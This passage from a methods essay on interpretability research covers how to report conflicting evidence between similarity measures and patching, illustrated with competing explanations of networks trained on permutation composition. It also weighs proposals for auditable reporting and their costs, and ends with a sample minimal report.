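| Unexplained conflict | "Feature overlap shows a large difference and patching a small one. Retraining the dictionary with other seeds did not remove the gap. We draw no conclusion about whether the routes differ." |

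Terms such as "confirmed" and "converging evidence" are accurate only when the researcher predicted the agreement. A conflict counts as explained only after the researcher has tested the explanation. A researcher who knows that CKA is unaffected by a shared shift, but hasn't removed the shift and measured again, can say only that a shift "may explain" the conflict.

### Two accounts of one network

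Conflicts between papers are harder to report because no single researcher is responsible for the comparison. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give an example of small networks trained to combine two permutations (reorderings of a list) into one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) concluded that the networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded that the networks instead sort permutations into sets, such as all those that put a given item in a given position, and rule out sets that can't contain the answer.

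Stander and colleagues reported the conflict well. They name the earlier study in their abstract and review its four main pieces of evidence in a separate section. Two of the four fit both accounts, and they could find the other two only in one simple special case.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later found that both accounts described real properties of individual neurons but didn't fully explain how the neurons work together. They tested each explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network in less time than trying every input would take. Their own account let them prove at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, while the account based on sets gave no useful minimum for any. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.

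The main problem with the first two studies seems to be that their tests couldn't distinguish a complete explanation from a partial one. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the set-based account could not describe, the results were in the same direction as before. Lan and colleagues say instead that methodological inconsistencies made the two studies incomparable, but this doesn't fit the papers well, since Stander and colleagues deliberately copied the earlier setup.

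To make such conflicts easier to find and resolve, Lan and colleagues propose:

- a public platform where researchers post replications, negative results and partial results, and can revise them at any time;
- guidelines that the community debates and updates there;
- software that tracks which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on, and warns readers when one of them fails.

Their example guidelines include reporting negative cases and running each method on a null baseline. They call the guidelines "guides, not doctrines" and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The platform has no users yet, so nobody knows whether researchers would contribute to it or it would reduce errors.

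Mahale answers their call with a protocol that one research team can follow without a platform. The team lists the defensible settings with a citation for each and publishes the code that turns results into claims. It then applies the filability criterion and reports how many runs it discarded under each setting. The protocol makes disagreement visible, but an uninformative claim can also pass, as the large random circuits did.

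### What full reporting costs

Extra similarity measures add almost no compute, but patching adds a lot. With three replacements for each of 2,000 prompts, the sample report needed 6,000 patched runs. Controls can take far more compute than the main comparison. Testing patching on 400 control sets of 100 pairs each, at three runs per pair, takes another 120,000 runs. A shared library of control results for the same model would make most of these control runs unnecessary.

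To keep the paper short, the 96 exploratory readings can go in a data file, as long as the paper gives their number and location. Anything that would change a reader's view of the main claim belongs in the paper itself.

The more serious problem is that readers can choose their favourite row, much as the data scientists chose their favourite method. Linde and colleagues raise a related concern about social science, that critics can take a wide spread of results out of context and use it to attack a field. Interactive displays don't solve this because, as Rohrer and colleagues object, they shift interpretation from the analyst to the reader. But leaving rows out is worse, because the researcher then makes the selection and readers can't see it. Naming the primary instrument and writing beside each row what it can and can't detect makes selective quotation easier to spot.

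### A minimum version

A small project can do without several dictionaries, hundreds of controls and a circuit search. It still needs the number of instruments, when the researcher chose the main one, its reading against a paraphrase baseline, one control of each kind, and the result that fits the conclusion least. This takes one paragraph:

> We ran cosine distance, CKA and feature overlap on 50 prompt pairs. We chose cosine distance as the main instrument after seeing all three results. It increased by 0.030 more after a name swap than after a two-word rewording (95% interval 0.002 to 0.058). It detected a difference in a model trained to use two routes, and none between two rewordings. Feature overlap also showed a difference. CKA showed none, and we have not tested why. We discarded 9 pairs whose outputs did not match. These results are exploratory.

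One control of each kind can show that an instrument fails badly, but it can't establish an error rate. The researcher should add more controls before making a stronger claim.
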